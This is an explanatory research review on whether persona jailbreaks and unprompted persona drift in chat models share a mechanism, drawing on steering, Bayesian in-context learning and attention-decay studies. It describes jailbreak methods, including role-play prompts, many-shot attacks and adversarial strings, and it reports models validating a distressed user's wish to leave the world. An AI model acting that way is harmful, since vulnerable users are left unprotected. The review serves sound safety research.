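# Do persona jailbreaks and unprompted persona drift in language models share a mechanism?

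## The two failures and what a shared mechanism would mean

A chat model is a large language model (a program that predicts text) that its developers have trained to converse as a helpful and harmless character, the Assistant. In a persona jailbreak, a user writes one or more prompts meant to make the model act as some other character who complies with harmful requests. In persona drift, the model leaves the Assistant character without anyone intending it, for instance in a conversation with a lonely or distressed user. The results can look alike, but whether they share a mechanism matters in practice because a defence built against attackers protects a distressed user only if it acts on something the two failures have in common.

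### From text predictor to Assistant

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires some model of how people behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate in this way.

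The Assistant is one more character in a document. Developers give the model a dialogue between a user and the Assistant. The model continues the text from the start of the Assistant's turn, and the user receives that continuation as the reply. This works to a degree without further training. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make helpful and accurate replies in the Assistant's turn more likely and harmful ones less likely.

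Marks and colleagues defend the view that the model is still predicting what a character would say, and that post-training has mostly settled who that character is. They say they do not know how complete this account is. Comparing jailbreaks with drift requires only their weaker claim that post-training favours the Assistant without deleting the other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude from their experiments that post-training ties models to the Assistant only loosely.

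During a conversation, a model works from the text in its context window. According to Anthropic's guide *Context windows*, this text includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool definitions, every earlier message from both sides, documents, tool results, and the reply in progress. At each turn, the model receives the whole record again with the new message added at the end. Anthropic's current Claude models hold up to a million tokens, the length of several long novels.

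A model's own replies become part of its input. If the tenth reply is slightly out of character, the eleventh continues a transcript in which the Assistant already talks that way. Since the weights stay fixed throughout the conversation, whatever pushes the model out of character has to come through the text in its context window. This is true of both jailbreaks and drift, so they share a mechanism in a trivial sense, and the interesting question is whether they also share one in a narrower sense.

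A language model draws on earlier text through an operation called attention. At each position, and repeatedly across its layers, the model weights every token so far by its relevance to the current computation and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. The weights in each calculation add up to one, so giving more weight to one passage leaves less for the others. A 200-token system prompt may be nearly all of the context at the start of a conversation and a fiftieth of it an hour later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and the hypothesis that the growing transcript had outweighed the system prompt. This is still a hypothesis, because a passage can receive more or less attention than its length would suggest.

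In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The standard demonstration puts a few worked examples, or shots, before a question. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model supplies the French. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include cases such as picking up a language new to the model from the prompt. A conversation supplies such material whether or not anyone intends it. If the Assistant has spoken as a devoted companion for twenty replies, those replies also serve as examples of how it speaks.

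### Activations, directions and projection

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A real activation has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the geometry. The activation (3, 4) is a point on a graph, three units to the right and four up. A direction is a line through this space along which some property varies, and (1, 0) is the direction pointing right. The projection of (3, 4) on (1, 0) is how far the point lies along that direction, which is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The second entry doesn't affect this projection, so (3, −4) also has projection 3, even though it is eight units away from (3, 4).

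Researchers often find a direction by averaging a model's activations over texts that have some property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. Lu and colleagues prompted three openly available models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and used this method to compute the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. They named it the Assistant Axis.

Displacement is the difference between a model's activations in some context and its activations as the default Assistant. If the default Assistant's activations were (5, 4) and a reply's were (3, 4), the displacement would be (−2, 0). Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In this example, adding (2, 0) would return the activations to (5, 4).

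### Routes out of character

Lu and colleagues identify three ways a model can fall out of character, based on case studies in which a person or another model played the user. The first is a single jailbreak prompt. In their example, the first message told Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, to be an information broker dealing in insider trading, and Qwen went on to answer unethical requests. The second is slow escalation by the user over a long conversation, with no single message that looks like an attack. The third is an ordinary conversation that goes wrong because of its content. In one case, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama replied cautiously at first, later presented the relationship as special, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind when it should have recognised an emergency.

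Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for all three routes. Using it only for the third avoids assuming an answer about the mechanism, though slow escalation can then count as either failure, depending on what the user wants. In another of their conversations, a simulated user kept pressing Qwen about its consciousness and rejecting its hedges. Qwen eventually assured the user, whose family had become worried, that the user was not losing touch with reality. The user pushed steadily but was not trying to extract anything harmful. The user's intention separates the two failures, but it affects the model only as far as it shows in the user's words. The difference in definitions is therefore not evidence that the model's computations differ.

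Many-shot jailbreaking is another kind of attack. The attacker fills one prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports tests with up to 256 such exchanges. The model still refused after a handful of exchanges but complied after large numbers of them, and the effect grew as a power law in the number of exchanges. This attack is useful for studying mechanism because an experimenter can vary that number directly, which is hard to do with whatever makes a conversation emotional.

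### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

The weakest claim is that both failures grow by the same law as context accumulates. To support it, a researcher would plot the odds of an out-of-character reply against the number of examples in an attack and against the number of turns in an ordinary conversation, and find the same form of curve. The evidence would be stronger if constants fitted to one curve predicted the other. Bigelow and colleagues give a serious example of this type of claim for a different pair of influences, prompt examples and steering. They fitted one equation to a small Llama model's behaviour under both, and its predictions for steering strengths not used in the fitting correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98. However, they mainly used yes-or-no questions about personas such as psychopathy, which are very different from a conversation. Drift would count against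 a common law if it stayed flat for many turns and then jumped with a single message, or if it grew steadily along a curve of another shape.

Even a good match would prove little by itself. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) lists many mechanisms that can produce power laws, and warns against hasty conclusions from a straight line on logarithmic axes. It is about how often events of different sizes occur, but the warning also applies to learning curves. Anthropic found the same kind of power law when the examples in the prompt taught harmless tasks. A matching curve for drift might therefore show only that drift and jailbreaks are both in-context learning, a category that also includes harmless tasks like the French vocabulary exercise.

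A second claim is that the two failures produce the same displacement inside the model. Displacements are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. High similarity between the displacements in jailbroken and drifted replies, measured at the same layers, would support the claim, as would a detector trained on jailbreaks that also flagged drifted conversations. Nearly perpendicular displacements, or a detector that failed to transfer, would count against it.

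Equal projections on one direction are not enough to show a shared mechanism, since two states can match on that direction and differ on others, as (3, 4) and (3, −4) do. Lu and colleagues found that a model told to play a demon ends up about as far from the Assistant as one told to play an angel, but goes along with harmful requests more often. A fair test therefore needs harmless role-play as a control, to check whether drift resembles a jailbreak more than it resembles the role-play.

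Researchers have already run tests like these between different types of jailbreak, with mixed results. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 between the vectors for different jailbreak types, and found that subtracting one type's vector could also counter other types. A similarity of 0.5 is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but the shared part still accounts for only a quarter of each vector's squared length. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), detectors trained on known attacks typically averaged under 70% accuracy on attack types missing from their training data, and often did worse than guessing. If attacks differ this much, there may be no single jailbreak displacement for drift to match, and drift has to be compared with persona jailbreaks in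 particular.

The third claim is that both failures have the same cause. If so, weakening the suspected cause should make both persona jailbreaks and drift rarer, and strengthening it should produce both in conversations that would otherwise have gone well. Alterations of the same size in unrelated directions should have much less effect. An alteration that reliably stopped persona jailbreaks without changing drift would be strong evidence against a common cause.

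However, suppressing both failures with the same alteration would not prove that they share a mechanism. An alteration that made every reply more cautious could suppress both without affecting the cause of either, just as aspirin lowers a fever whether it comes from flu or an infected wound.

A remedy that works also does not identify one direction as the cause. Suppose that the later layers of the two-number model use only the first number. Adding (2, 0) then has the same effect on the output as adding (2, 7), so no test of the output can determine which is the real direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this for small alterations, whose effects are roughly linear. They then steered two small models on traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to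 the steering direction shifted the measured trait by about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, which is negligible by the usual convention. In one case, two methods of extracting a direction for sentiment gave vectors pointing largely in opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but steering with either gave much the same result. Perhaps neither vector had much effect at that strength, but the proof does not depend on this case.

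An alteration can also work through pathways that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common techniques push activations outside their natural range, and constructed examples in which this activates a dormant pathway that happens to give the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested real models for this problem. In two older model families, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only for interventions deliberately kept away from the main directions of the model's activity. Their method can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, and they did not test personas. The risk looks modest for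 most interventions, but a result about personas would be more convincing if the altered activations stayed within the range the model produces on its own.

### Different triggers, one state

In an intermediate case, different triggers lead to one shared internal state, which then produces the bad behaviour. Altering that state should change both failures, while altering a trigger should change only one. For example, a filter that removes role-play instructions might stop a persona jailbreak but do nothing about drift in a conversation with a distressed user. This account would also fail if the two failures ended in distinguishable internal states, or if altering the supposedly shared state corrected only one of them.

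Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, built something close to this. They further trained two models on replies from a malicious character, which in some versions appeared only after a trigger phrase. They also wrote prompts that suited the character. The original models complied with harmful requests in these prompts 1% and 0% of the time, while the retrained models complied 76% and 81% of the time. In the retrained Qwen model, successful attacks using either the trigger phrase or the matching prompts raised the projection on a single "evil" direction, while harmful requests that failed left it near its baseline. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The malicious character also came from their own training, and they did not test whether an ordinary conversation could bring it out.

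*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) takes up the argument that post-training leaves the Assistant character underspecified, and that the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. On this argument, without a human partner the model's character converges on whatever training reinforced most. An attractor is a state that many different starting points lead to, and drifting conversations might end in one. Persona jailbreaks would share this mechanism only if they led to the same state, whichever character the attacker had asked for.

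## Theory: conversation as evidence about which character is speaking

A program that continues a document needs some estimate of who is speaking in it. If a transcript opens with a polite assistant declining to name a drug dosage, the assistant's next line will probably be polite and careful too. If the same speaker has spent three pages professing love for the user, a careful line is less likely. The Bayesian account of jailbreaks and drift treats the conversation so far as evidence about which character is speaking in the Assistant's turn, and the reply as whatever the best-supported characters would say next. On this account, jailbreaks and drift both result from evidence for a different character, which an attacker fabricates and a distressed user provides unintentionally.

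In one form of this theory, from Marks and colleagues, pre-training leaves a model with a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant, such as helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example raises the weight of the versions that would have given the desired reply and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further. They argue that many-shot jailbreaking works because the invented exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with every request.

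### Prior odds plus evidence

Bayes' rule makes this idea precise. Suppose the speaker is either the default Assistant or a devoted companion, and the odds that it is the companion start at 1 to 400. A reply that the companion would write 20 times as often as the Assistant would multiplies those odds by 20, raising them to 1 to 20. A second reply with the same ratio makes the odds even.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the log odds on the companion start at about −6, each reply adds about 3, and the total reaches 0, which means even odds, after the second reply. In general:

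log odds now = log odds at the start + log (probability of the conversation if the companion is speaking ÷ its probability if the Assistant is speaking)

The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts log odds into probability. Log odds of −6 correspond to a probability of 0.25%, −3 to about 5%, 0 to 50% and 3 to about 95%. The first reply therefore raised the companion's probability by less than 5 percentage points and the second by 45, although both provided the same amount of evidence. Someone who sees only the replies could notice little change for a long time and then an abrupt change of character, even if the evidence built up steadily.

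### An equation for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an equation that they could fit to a model's behaviour. It gives the log odds that the model acts as a chosen target persona:

log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log odds with no examples and no steering. For a persona that post-training has suppressed, b is well below zero. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ (gamma) measures how much evidence they carry. The strength of steering is m, and a is the change in log odds that one unit of steering produces. Since the steering term does not contain N, steering changes the prior, in Bayesian terms, without changing how much the model learns from examples. The steering term assumes that the model represents a persona as a direction in its activations, and that log odds rise in proportion to the projection on that direction.

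The exponent 1−α accounts for models learning less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues start with a rule from research on human concept learning, in which a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log probability for each answer that does not fit it. Under this rule, total evidence would grow in proportion to N. But earlier experiments, including those on many-shot jailbreaking, had found that the amount models learn from each example declines as a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α. The sum over N examples is approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ is the constant A/(1−α). Evidence grows in proportion to N if α is 0, and as the square root of N if α is 0.5, in which case the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the first.

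Redundancy could explain the slowdown. After fifty boastful replies, another is unsurprising whichever character is speaking, so it adds little evidence about which one it is. However, Bigelow and colleagues derive the discount from measurements, not from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would not apply it.

The target persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

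N∗ = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The crossover then comes at 6² = 36 examples if γ = 1 and at 24² = 576 if γ = 0.25, so evidence a quarter as strong requires sixteen times as many examples.

| Examples in the context | Probability of the persona, γ = 1 | Probability of the persona, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 5% | 0.5% |
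| 36 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 98% | 3% |
| 576 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The middle and right-hand columns come from the same equation and differ only in the strength of the evidence. Suppose the middle column describes an attack built from blatant examples, and the right-hand column describes an ordinary conversation that only hints at another character. After 100 exchanges, the attack has almost succeeded while the conversation looks stable, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the two have nothing in common.

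That comparison assumes the same target persona in both cases. A devoted companion is presumably closer to the default Assistant than a psychopath is, so drift towards a companion might start from b = −3. The crossover with weak evidence then falls from 576 to 144. Because b and γ are both unknown for drift, the equation can fit a conversation that goes wrong quickly, slowly or not at all before it ends.

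The equation makes one prediction that avoids part of this problem. Suppose a = 2 and an experimenter steers one unit away from the persona, so that the log odds start at −8 instead of −6. The crossover moves from 36 to 64 with strong evidence, and from 576 to 1,024 with weak evidence. Both rise by a factor of 16/9, because γ cancels out of the ratio. If a jailbreak and a drifting conversation lead to the same character, with the same a, b and α, then the same amount of steering should delay both by the same factor, and checking this doesn't require knowing γ for either. This test would be stricter than showing that steering helps in both cases. Bigelow and colleagues did not run it, since all their contexts were lists of examples.

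### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions asking the model whether it would say a given statement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 examples, all consistent with the persona. For every combination of prompt length and steering strength, they averaged the model's answers over 100 random prompts. They then fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages per persona.

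On Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with behaviour at held-out steering strengths and 0.97 with the crossover points. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B. The overall correlation was also 0.98 on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but that model took on the personas after only a few examples. One large model is not enough to establish a trend, but it suggests that results from small models could understate how quickly larger ones change character.

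The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because the left-out data usually lay between steering strengths used in the fit, so the equation was not tested on longer prompts, a new persona or a different kind of text. Many of the averages are also close to 0 or 1, where almost any S-shaped curve fits well. The crossover correlation is more informative because it concerns the steep part of the curve.

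Bigelow and colleagues also tested traits that the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science or music, and the correlation fell to 0.87. In some of these cases the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than with the suppressed personas. A sympathetic companion may have more in common with these traits than with psychopathy, so the equation could describe drift less well. In another test, the model learned scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news, and the correlation was 0.96. That task involves no character, so a good fit does not show that the model is working out who is speaking.

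At high steering strengths, the answers fell back to fifty-fifty no matter how many examples the prompt contained. In one other small model, steering had no clear effect.

### Why suppressed behaviour returns

In the equation, post-training could lower b, making an unwanted persona less likely at the start, or lower γ, making the model slower to pick it up from the context. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these happens. In its version of the equation, the weight of each candidate task is its prior multiplied by p^(Kn), where p is the probability the task gives to one example, n is the number of examples, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from them.

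The first experiments used small models trained on artificial text from five known sources. Further training favoured one source, and prompts full of examples then tested whether the models could return to the others. Modest amounts of ordinary fine-tuning changed the prior a great deal and the models' knowledge of each source much less. Larger models needed more training before the unwanted sources stopped coming back. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, also changed the models' knowledge of the sources, even the favoured one. As the amount of this training increased, every law tested fitted the results less well.

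Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Tuning had lowered the prior on harmful compliance and on three personality traits, which delayed these behaviours, but their estimated probability still rose close to its maximum as examples accumulated. The researchers suggest that tuning may have used too little computation, relative to pre-training, to prevent this. Developers have since scaled up post-training, so the result may not hold for newer models, although Marks and colleagues report an impression that thinking in terms of personas did not get worse at predicting model behaviour during 2025.

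If this result holds for drift, an ordinary conversation that carried enough evidence could bring back a suppressed character without an attacker. Arora and colleagues tested only lists of examples, so their results don't show whether ordinary conversations ever carry that much.

They also conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, their Bayesian law had an average normalised error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation and 0.168 for a plain power law. The Bayesian law did best at extrapolating from the first 5% of a curve, but they report that comparison for the small artificial models. With two candidates, their formula makes log odds grow in proportion to the number of examples, while Bigelow and colleagues need log odds to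 grow more slowly, as a power of that number with an exponent below one. Both laws fit the data they were tested on well, so a good fit does not establish how evidence adds up.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by proof. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight w and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − w. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Suppose that each sentence drawn from the bad component adds, on average, more than β to the log odds that the bad component is the source. Suppose also that the bad component's expected score never rises above some negative number, whatever the prompt. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

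(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is less than ε above that number.

This is worrying because the number of sentences needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so even a very small w offers little protection. If w is about two in a billion, log(1/w) is 20, and with β = 10 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. These values of w and β are realistic for Llama models, for which Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the normal chat version, whose behaviour shifted after roughly three sentences.

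Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two components, so treating the model as one assumes little. The stronger assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. The shrinking evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' work violates the simple form of this condition. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker condition, in which distinguishability decays as a power law, can replace it, though this changes the relation between w and the length of the prompt. Nobody can extract the true bad component from a model, so their measurements rely on fine-tuned stand-ins.

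For drift, the more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists. The proof builds that prompt from sentences from the bad component. An attacker can search for such a prompt, but a lonely user is not sampling from the bad component, and the theorem does not establish how often ordinary messages would have the same effect. It therefore does not imply that every long conversation eventually goes wrong.

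Another of their theorems deals with conversations. A well-aligned model's early replies will most likely come from the good component, and once they are in the transcript they count as evidence for it. To guarantee misbehaviour, the user has to outweigh them with extra text, roughly in proportion to the length of the model's replies. Their estimates imply about 1.5 to 3 additional sentences for each sentence of good behaviour. That much text is enough to guarantee misbehaviour, but a cleverly chosen prompt could be shorter.

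After a slip, the same reasoning works in reverse, and an intimate reply counts as evidence that the companion is speaking. Drift could therefore reinforce itself, even if the user contributes little after the first few turns. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids the model's early resistance because the attacker writes both sides of the conversation.

Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in a model that had not been through post-training. They conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer at the start but easier to distinguish, and therefore easier to bring out with the right text. Arora and colleagues found that post-training mainly changes the prior, though they used different models and measures. The disagreement matters for drift because post-training would increase the effect of each out-of-character sentence only if Wolf and colleagues' conjecture is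 right.

### What an ordinary conversation adds

Lu and colleagues saw drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. Length alone cannot explain this difference, because coding conversations should then drift too. Treating conversation as evidence does explain it, since a request to fix a loop favours the Assistant character, while a confession of loneliness may not.

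Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, however, leave out much of ordinary conversation, and every persona example they use fits the persona. Their formula allows for a mixture: the evidence becomes γN^(−α) multiplied by the difference between the number of examples that fit the persona and the number that don't. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, 36 consistent examples contribute 6 and cancel a starting log-odds of −6. If 9 of the 36 go against the persona, the contribution drops to 3, and the persona's probability is 5% instead of 50%. Under this formula, a model that goes against the persona a quarter of the time would be far more stable than the main results suggest, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test this.

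Averaging can also hide sudden changes within a conversation. If 100 conversations each flip from Assistant to companion at a single message, with the flips scattered between turn 10 and turn 60, their average rises in a smooth curve even though none of them changes gradually. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, and note that their model describes these better than the raw data. Their results therefore don't establish that evidence builds up smoothly within one conversation, which is what matters to the person having it. A sudden flip would refute the claim that every turn carries evidence of the same kind in steadily shrinking amounts. It would still be consistent with Bayes' rule, because one message can carry a great deal of evidence, as an instruction to play a villain presumably does.

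The theory also allows only two alternatives, the target persona and everything else. A jailbreak usually has a target, but drift may not. Suppose the Assistant starts at 98%, with a companion and a mystic at 1% each, and the conversation makes both of them 60 times likelier relative to the Assistant. The Assistant falls to 45% and the other two rise to about 28% each. The model now speaks as another character more than half the time, although the Assistant is still the most likely single character. An experiment that tracked only the companion would not show that the Assistant had fallen below half.

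The largest gap is the lack of an estimate of γ. None of these studies measured how much evidence a user's emotional disclosure carries about the character replying to it. The method in *BayesBench* (2026) could be adapted to do this. It presents the facts of a social dispute one at a time, either with the model's replies fixed at "Noted." or in a live conversation between a simulated user and a model acting as an advisor. After each step, a multiple-choice question kept out of the conversation's history measures the probability the model assigns to the person having been in the wrong. Asking instead which of several characters would give the next reply would yield a value of γ for each kind of message. Comparing the fixed replies with the live ones would also help separate the user's influence from that of the model's own words.

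Without such an estimate, the account explains drift too easily, because one can always say that a conversation that went wrong must have contained evidence for another character.

### Objections to persona selection

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post objected that their evidence generally consists of results explained after the fact. One of their main examples is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code goes on to express broadly malicious wishes. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. The commenter replied that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well, since most people who write insecure code are merely careless. The commenter thought predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

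The authors replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training. They also cited a cleaner case, in which a model trained to use outdated bird names began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The commenter admitted that this case would be harder to explain away. After this exchange, persona selection remains a reasonable account of training, but neither example involves drift within a conversation, where the weights don't change.

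Supporters of the Bayesian account also describe failures that it doesn't explain. Attackers have used optimisation to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that a model treats such a string as evidence that the Assistant is compliant, and think it more likely that the string exploits a flaw in how the model simulates the character. They also mention models that eventually produce text resembling their pre-training data when asked to repeat one word many times. These models have stopped voicing the Assistant without switching to another character. So even if the Bayesian account is entirely correct, it would show that drift shares a mechanism with persona jailbreaks, but not with every kind of attack.

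The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that persona theory predicts some effects of training, for example that developers can select for human concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless", but calls it an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave later. Marks and colleagues do not claim it is complete either. The two sides disagree mostly about how far to rely on the theory for future systems, which has little bearing on whether it explains why a present-day chatbot ends up playing a companion.

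### Belief or role play

Bigelow and colleagues describe their equation as a model of "belief". They measure the probability of an answer that fits the persona and assume that this equals the model's belief in the persona. A more cautious description is role play, which means only that, given the context, the model produces what a certain character would say. The equation fits equally well under either description. A similar choice comes up when a model's internal representation of factual claims shifts during a conversation.

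*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers some support for the stronger description. Llama-3.1-70B wrote one-sentence news summaries as 22 different characters. The same model, speaking as the default Assistant, was then asked whether it had written them. The probability of a "yes" was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. The paper hypothesizes that the model weighs whether it or someone else wrote the text, using the Assistant as its reference point. That would fit the Bayesian account, but a simpler process that checks whether the style sounds like the Assistant's could also explain the results.

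The two descriptions might lead to different expectations about recovery. If the model is only playing a part, a brief request to stop could bring the Assistant back at once. If the conversation has changed an estimate of who is speaking, the request has to outweigh the accumulated evidence. In the worked example with γ = 1, the log odds after 100 examples are +4. A request would have to be about 55 times as likely in a transcript where the Assistant is speaking as in one where the other character is to bring them back to zero. A direct request to drop the role might well be that strong. If so, quick recovery would be compatible with both descriptions.

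## Theory: how attention shifts as a conversation grows

The Bayesian account attributes both failures to an inference about who is speaking. Two other accounts start instead from the fixed total of attention that all the text in the context has to share. One holds that the system prompt's influence fades as the conversation grows, and the other that good and bad continuations compete and the added text can change which one wins.

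### Attention decay

Attention decay is the hypothesis that a growing transcript outweighs the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, with one playing the user. Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100, which assigned, for example, a character, an answer format or a language. They then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, and had a short program score the new answer from 0 to 1. If the instruction was to reply in French, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

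In 200 conversations of eight rounds each, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost about 10%. Both models are old, but in 2026 *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found drift in a group of four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the smaller Llama 2 7B. They took one attention head (one of many attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer) and added up the weight it gave to the system prompt in twelve conversations. This share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between rounds, whereas evenly spread attention would make it fall smoothly with every new token. They explain this with a proof about a simplified model, in which the model's own words stay in the narrow region of activation space that the system prompt occupies,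 while a user's words can fall outside that region and widen it. If this explanation is right, the drop in attention depends on what the user writes as well as how much.

They say they have shown only that drift and attention decay occur together. The evidence is weaker than that, because the main drift result and the attention measurement come from different models.

The proposed remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the weights on all other tokens shrink to a total of 80%. This made Llama 2 70B follow its instructions more consistently but lowered its score on a standard knowledge test. For the same drop in score, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better late in the conversation. These results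 fit the attention-decay hypothesis, but extra attention to an instruction could make a model follow it more closely whether or not attention had decayed.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Xiang (2026) measured the fading more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, by giving models of up to 1.5 billion parameters two different prompts followed by the same human-written text. Any difference in the activations along that text had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about −0.55 to −0.7, so after ten times as much text, between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter of it remained. If attention were spread evenly and the prompt acted only through direct attention to it, a tenth would remain. More remains because later tokens also carry information from the prompt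 forward.

Xiang agrees with Li and colleagues that dilution causes the fading, but found that attention weights measure it poorly, because some tokens receive a lot of attention while contributing little information. That weakens Li and colleagues' measurement, which consists of such weights. Xiang also tried boosting attention to the instruction, with the boost increasing as the text grew. The models tended to follow the instruction better in multi-turn conversations, but a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well. So the benefit came from the extra attention and did not depend on cancelling the decay.

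A software fault let Fraile Navarro (2026) test what happens when the system prompt disappears altogether. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* describes an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had supplied Paul's persona in the system prompt only on the first turn, but had kept the conversation history. In experiments that reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, and restoring the persona fixed all ten sessions in which Fraile Navarro tried it. With the persona in place on every turn, none of 46 tests failed.

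The agent typically fell back on its trained identity, Claude, as attention decay would predict if the prompt had no influence left. But the failures did not build up gradually. They were near their maximum rate after one automated status check and no more frequent after fifteen. After a conversation with a person that was rich in Paul's character, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else, even with the persona gone from the system prompt, so the transcript can evidently sustain a character for a while. The 46 successes are weaker evidence against gradual decay, because the persona and its related instructions were about 17,000 characters long and a few short status checks would hardly dilute them.

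Other results count against length as the main cause of drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with 23 models and found that compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter summary, did not reliably reduce drift. Compaction should have helped if length were the main cause, unless the summary itself carried the drift forward. Restating the instructions late in the session restored the expected manner of speaking on the benchmark's test questions.

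*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared reminders in 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, while adding a few sentences about the specific behaviour that had drifted reduced it by 87%. If models drifted only because they attended less to the description as the conversation grew, repeating it should have worked better. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the tailored sentences drew on the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, and every reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

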